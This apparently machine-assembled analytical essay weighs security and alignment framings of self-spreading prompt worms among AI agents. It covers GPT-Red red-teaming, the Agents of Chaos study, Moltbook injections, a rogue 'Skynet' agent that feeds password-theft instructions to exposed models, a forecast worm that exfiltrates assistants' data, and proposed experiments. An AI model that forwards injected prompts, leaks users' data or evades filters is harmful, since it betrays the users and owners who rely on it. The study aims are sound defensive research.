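| Findings about prompts do not carry over to weight-level replication | Security | Check whether models that resist one also resist the other | No direct test | The comparison uses different models or tasks |

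There is little evidence on variants, though Papadopoulos and colleagues found some signs of adaptation through selection in longer runs of their mind viruses. *Persona Parasitology*, an essay on AI characters that spread between users and models, predicts that, if selection is strong, the characters will specialise within about a year, with some keeping up long relationships with one user and others getting users to post a lot online. If they still all looked alike in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. The result would bear only indirectly on text that agents pass to one another, because these characters spread through people. The essay also suggests asking whether a new variant looks like the product of careful reasoning or of blind selection. That question is also useful for self-spreading prompts, because an agent that deliberately rewrites a prompt to get past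 a filter is more worrying than one whose careless paraphrase happens to work.

Results from successive models support the security view. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections and scores above 97% on several tests of indirect ones, according to Help Net Security. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that attacks succeeded steadily less often from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is about as robust as Claude Opus 4.5. But OpenAI has trained every release since GPT-5.3 on GPT-Red's attacks, so part of the decline may reflect practice against this one attacker. An attacker that the developer has never trained against would provide a fairer test. That attacker could still do much of its work in simulation. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red attacked a live AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office and met all three of its goals, including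 cutting an item's price to 50 cents.

Permissions are easy to get wrong in a study. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six OpenClaw agents that had email accounts and shared chat channels. Unsafe practices passed from one agent to another. But the agents could run any command and rewrite their own instructions, and they took messages from strangers, which OpenClaw's security advice warns against. A security engineer would expect trouble in that set-up, so the study can't show that unsafe practices would still spread under sound permissions. The agents also seldom acted on their own initiative, even when told to, and usually asked a person for instructions. If that is typical, self-spreading prompts that nobody wrote should be rare for now.

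The Toronto worm provides limited evidence about weight-level replication. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026) reports that only 44% of the worm's individual attempts to exploit a machine succeeded, and that most failures came from badly formed attack code rather than poor strategy. Self-spreading prompts usually fail because one model doesn't send them or another doesn't take them up. If the obstacles are this different, how well a model resists these prompts may be a poor guide to whether it could copy its weights.

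### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum where only AI agents were supposed to post, opened on 28 January 2026 and had over 150,000 registered agents within three days. Posts soon appeared about the agents' consciousness, a religion called Crustafarianism, the end of humanity and a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Edwards (2026) concluded in *The rise of Moltbook* that the agents' software now had every component a prompt worm needs. Researchers at the Simula laboratory had already found hidden injections in 506 posts, 2.6% of their sample.

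People may have been behind some of this, so Moltbook is not clearly a case of spread without an author. It would have been the first large one if agents had thought of all this themselves and passed it to one another. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have, and that a badly configured database let outsiders change any post. Edwards also describes a project that offered agents a way to clone themselves across servers in exchange for a cryptocurrency. He thought the most likely explanation was that a person was trying to get money out of the agents' owners.

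Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure how much of the activity came from people. The agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, but a person can prompt one at any time. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.3. Li took values below 0.5 as a sign that the agent was acting alone and values above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15% fell below 0.5 and 55% were above 1.

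Li then looked for the first account to post on each of six viral themes. None of these accounts was clearly autonomous. Consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion all began with accounts that posted irregularly. The manifestos against humanity began with an account that posted somewhat regularly, but the manifestos' share of posts fell to a seventh after the site went offline for 44 hours and owners had to log their agents in again. Agents' references to "my human" echoed the site's instructions. The origin of the private language was unclear.

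The timing measure is less reliable than these results suggest. It had no significant association with promotional content or with the kind of owner, so Li relies on the shutdown to validate it. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 88% had irregular timing. Li attributes this to regular agents having to wait for their owners to notice the outage. Li contradicts this elsewhere, explaining a high share of regular agents in the days after the restart by saying that they needed no manual set-up and returned before the humans.

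Timing also can't show who wrote a post, because an owner can write an agent's opinions into its configuration files and let it post on schedule. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a later study, found that these files largely determine what Moltbook agents believe and discuss, and that people got around the site's checks to run large spam and prompt-injection campaigns.

Copies are just as hard to interpret. An earlier analysis that Li cites found that about a third of all messages duplicated viral templates. Both a successful self-spreading prompt and a spammer's script would leave many duplicates. Four accounts wrote about a third of all comments, almost all of them on one day, and when several of the four commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds. Li reports that 91% of the viral content appeared in new posts instead of replies and takes this as a sign that people were broadcasting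 it, but a prompt that told agents to write new posts would produce the same pattern.

Strange and much-copied posts were therefore likely on either view, and their L is close to 1. The known attempts at self-spreading prompts did not get far on Moltbook, which slightly favours the security view. This evidence is weak because each post competed with thousands of others, and a prompt that fails on a crowded forum might still succeed in a small team. Edwards points out that the companies whose models ran the agents can see an agent's instructions and its use of tools. They could have gathered better evidence by checking whether an agent wrote a post after reading a similar one or after its owner asked for it.

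### The record outside laboratories

As of 19 November 2026, no confirmed outbreak of a self-spreading prompt had been reported outside a laboratory. CBINEWS reports that OpenAI has seen no sign of the self-copying injections from its training in a real security incident. The Copilot for Word worm is a researcher's demonstration. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents influenced one another without an outside attacker, but their shared task explains much of what they did.

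The nearest real-world case is an agent that the security firm Symantec calls Skynet. It attacked a Symantec honeypot, a decoy that looks like an unprotected AI system, and exposed its full instructions in the process. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* describes them. The agent looks for exposed AI models, presents password theft to them as routine programming, and uses them to mine cryptocurrency and find more systems to take over. It can take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The text travels to other models, but Symantec gives no number of victims, so nobody can estimate R. The case fits the security view because people built the agent and it depends on systems that their owners left open.

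Google reported a more autonomous attack in November. According to Kumari's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*, a group of AI agents compared software before and after security updates to find the flaws the updates had fixed, then attacked systems that still had them. No person took part in finding or exploiting the flaws. But the agents broke in through faulty software and did not need to persuade another agent to repeat anything.

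The lack of detected outbreaks is weak evidence because some might go unnoticed. Defenders look for stolen data and strange network traffic, and a harmless idea spreading through agents' notes would produce neither. If only half of all cases of authorless spread were detected, a year without a detected case would have an L of about 0.87 instead of 0.74.

### A forecast to check

In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* (18 August 2026), the security writer Daniel Miessler describes a scenario for the first big AI hack. An attacker spends months or years collecting email addresses and other ways to reach people's AI systems, then waits until most people have AI reading their messages. Miessler expects this to be very likely by late 2026 or early 2027, and he expects open models to match GPT-6 or Anthropic's Fable 5 by then. The attacker prepares injections that work on both commercial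 and open models. Each infected assistant sends out its owner's private data and forwards the injection to the owner's contacts.

Miessler gives no probability and no threshold for success. A reasonable test would be whether, by 31 March 2027, an independent investigation confirms that one prompt spread through assistants at 100 or more organisations, forwarded by the assistants themselves. The last requirement would exclude attacks like ZombieAgent. The attacker also needs several steps to succeed. If there are five, and each has an 80% chance of succeeding given that the earlier ones did, the chance that all five succeed is about 33%.

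He also describes a quieter version in which the attacker uses the stolen passwords sparingly and victims don't notice for months. If nothing has been discovered by the end of March, that will rule out the loud version but not the quiet one.

A worm like Miessler's has an attacker, so an outbreak would show that the problem is more serious but not that it needs alignment researchers. In the earlier invented comparison, worms would have to be 2.5 times as severe before research on them matched the best other alignment project. A large outbreak would also attract more security engineers, and if the share of the work that others would do rose from 80% to 90%, that threshold would rise to five times. An outbreak would favour the alignment view only if the worm also spread among agents with sound permissions.

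### Three affordable studies

An experiment could test whether models pass text on because they mistake it for an order or because they agree with it. Researchers would first ask each model, in separate sessions, what it thinks of many harmless proposals, such as conventions for naming files. They would choose ten it supports and ten it opposes, matched for length, and add to each the same request to pass it on. In half of the trials, they would disguise the proposal as part of the user's instructions. In the other half, they would accurately label it as coming from a stranger's agent. The agents could only write notes and send messages. The researchers would wipe each agent's context and see whether it still passed the proposal to a new agent.

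On the security view, accurate labels should stop most of the spread whatever the model thinks of the proposal, while on the alignment view, proposals the model supports should keep spreading. With 100 trials in each of the four conditions, the researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 30% and 50%, or somewhat less if results depend heavily on the particular proposal. Testing eight models would take 3,200 trials, which a small group could afford at an assumed cost of one dollar per trial. If the eight were an older and a newer model from each of four companies, the study would also show whether more capable models pass on more of what they endorse.

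A different study would test whether prompts adapt without anyone designing the changes. Agents would reword a harmless prompt only as they passed it on, whereas the mind-virus experiments used a separate model to improve the prompt. Researchers would start six separate lines of five copies each and expose four new agents to each copy. They would draw the next five copies at random from each line's successful infections, so wordings that spread well would leave more descendants. After 25 rounds, or 3,000 exposures in all, they would compare the original with the final versions on agents that had seen neither.

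To separate selection from random drift, the experiment would include six control lines in which agents reword the prompt without trying to infect anyone and researchers choose the next copies at random. If the final versions spread better than both the original and the controls, the text has adapted without an author. That would support the alignment view only moderately, because security engineers also know how to deal with threats that change. The support would be stronger if the adapted text had also lost its original payload and acquired a new aim.

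The third study would measure R in real use, at a willing company whose staff use agents that message one another. Researchers would plant a harmless prompt in 100 agents in each of three groups of teams. The prompt would instruct an agent to add a code word to its next message and repeat the request. One group would keep its usual set-up, one would get a short warning in each agent's instructions, and one would get both the warning and identity files that agents can't edit. All agents on a team would be in the same group, since agents mostly write to their own team. The company's mail server would remove the prompt from anything sent outside, and the trial would stop after two weeks or 1,000 infections.

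If an outbreak dies out on its own, the earlier formula for its size can be turned round to estimate R:

R = 1 − (agents infected at the start / all agents infected)

With 100 agents at the start, a total of 125 gives an R of 0.2, and a total of 400 gives 0.75. If the security view is right, R should be low in both protected groups. R might also be below 1 in the group with the usual set-up, so the researchers need that group for comparison to tell whether the defences made a difference. They should also try prompts developed specifically to get past the warning.
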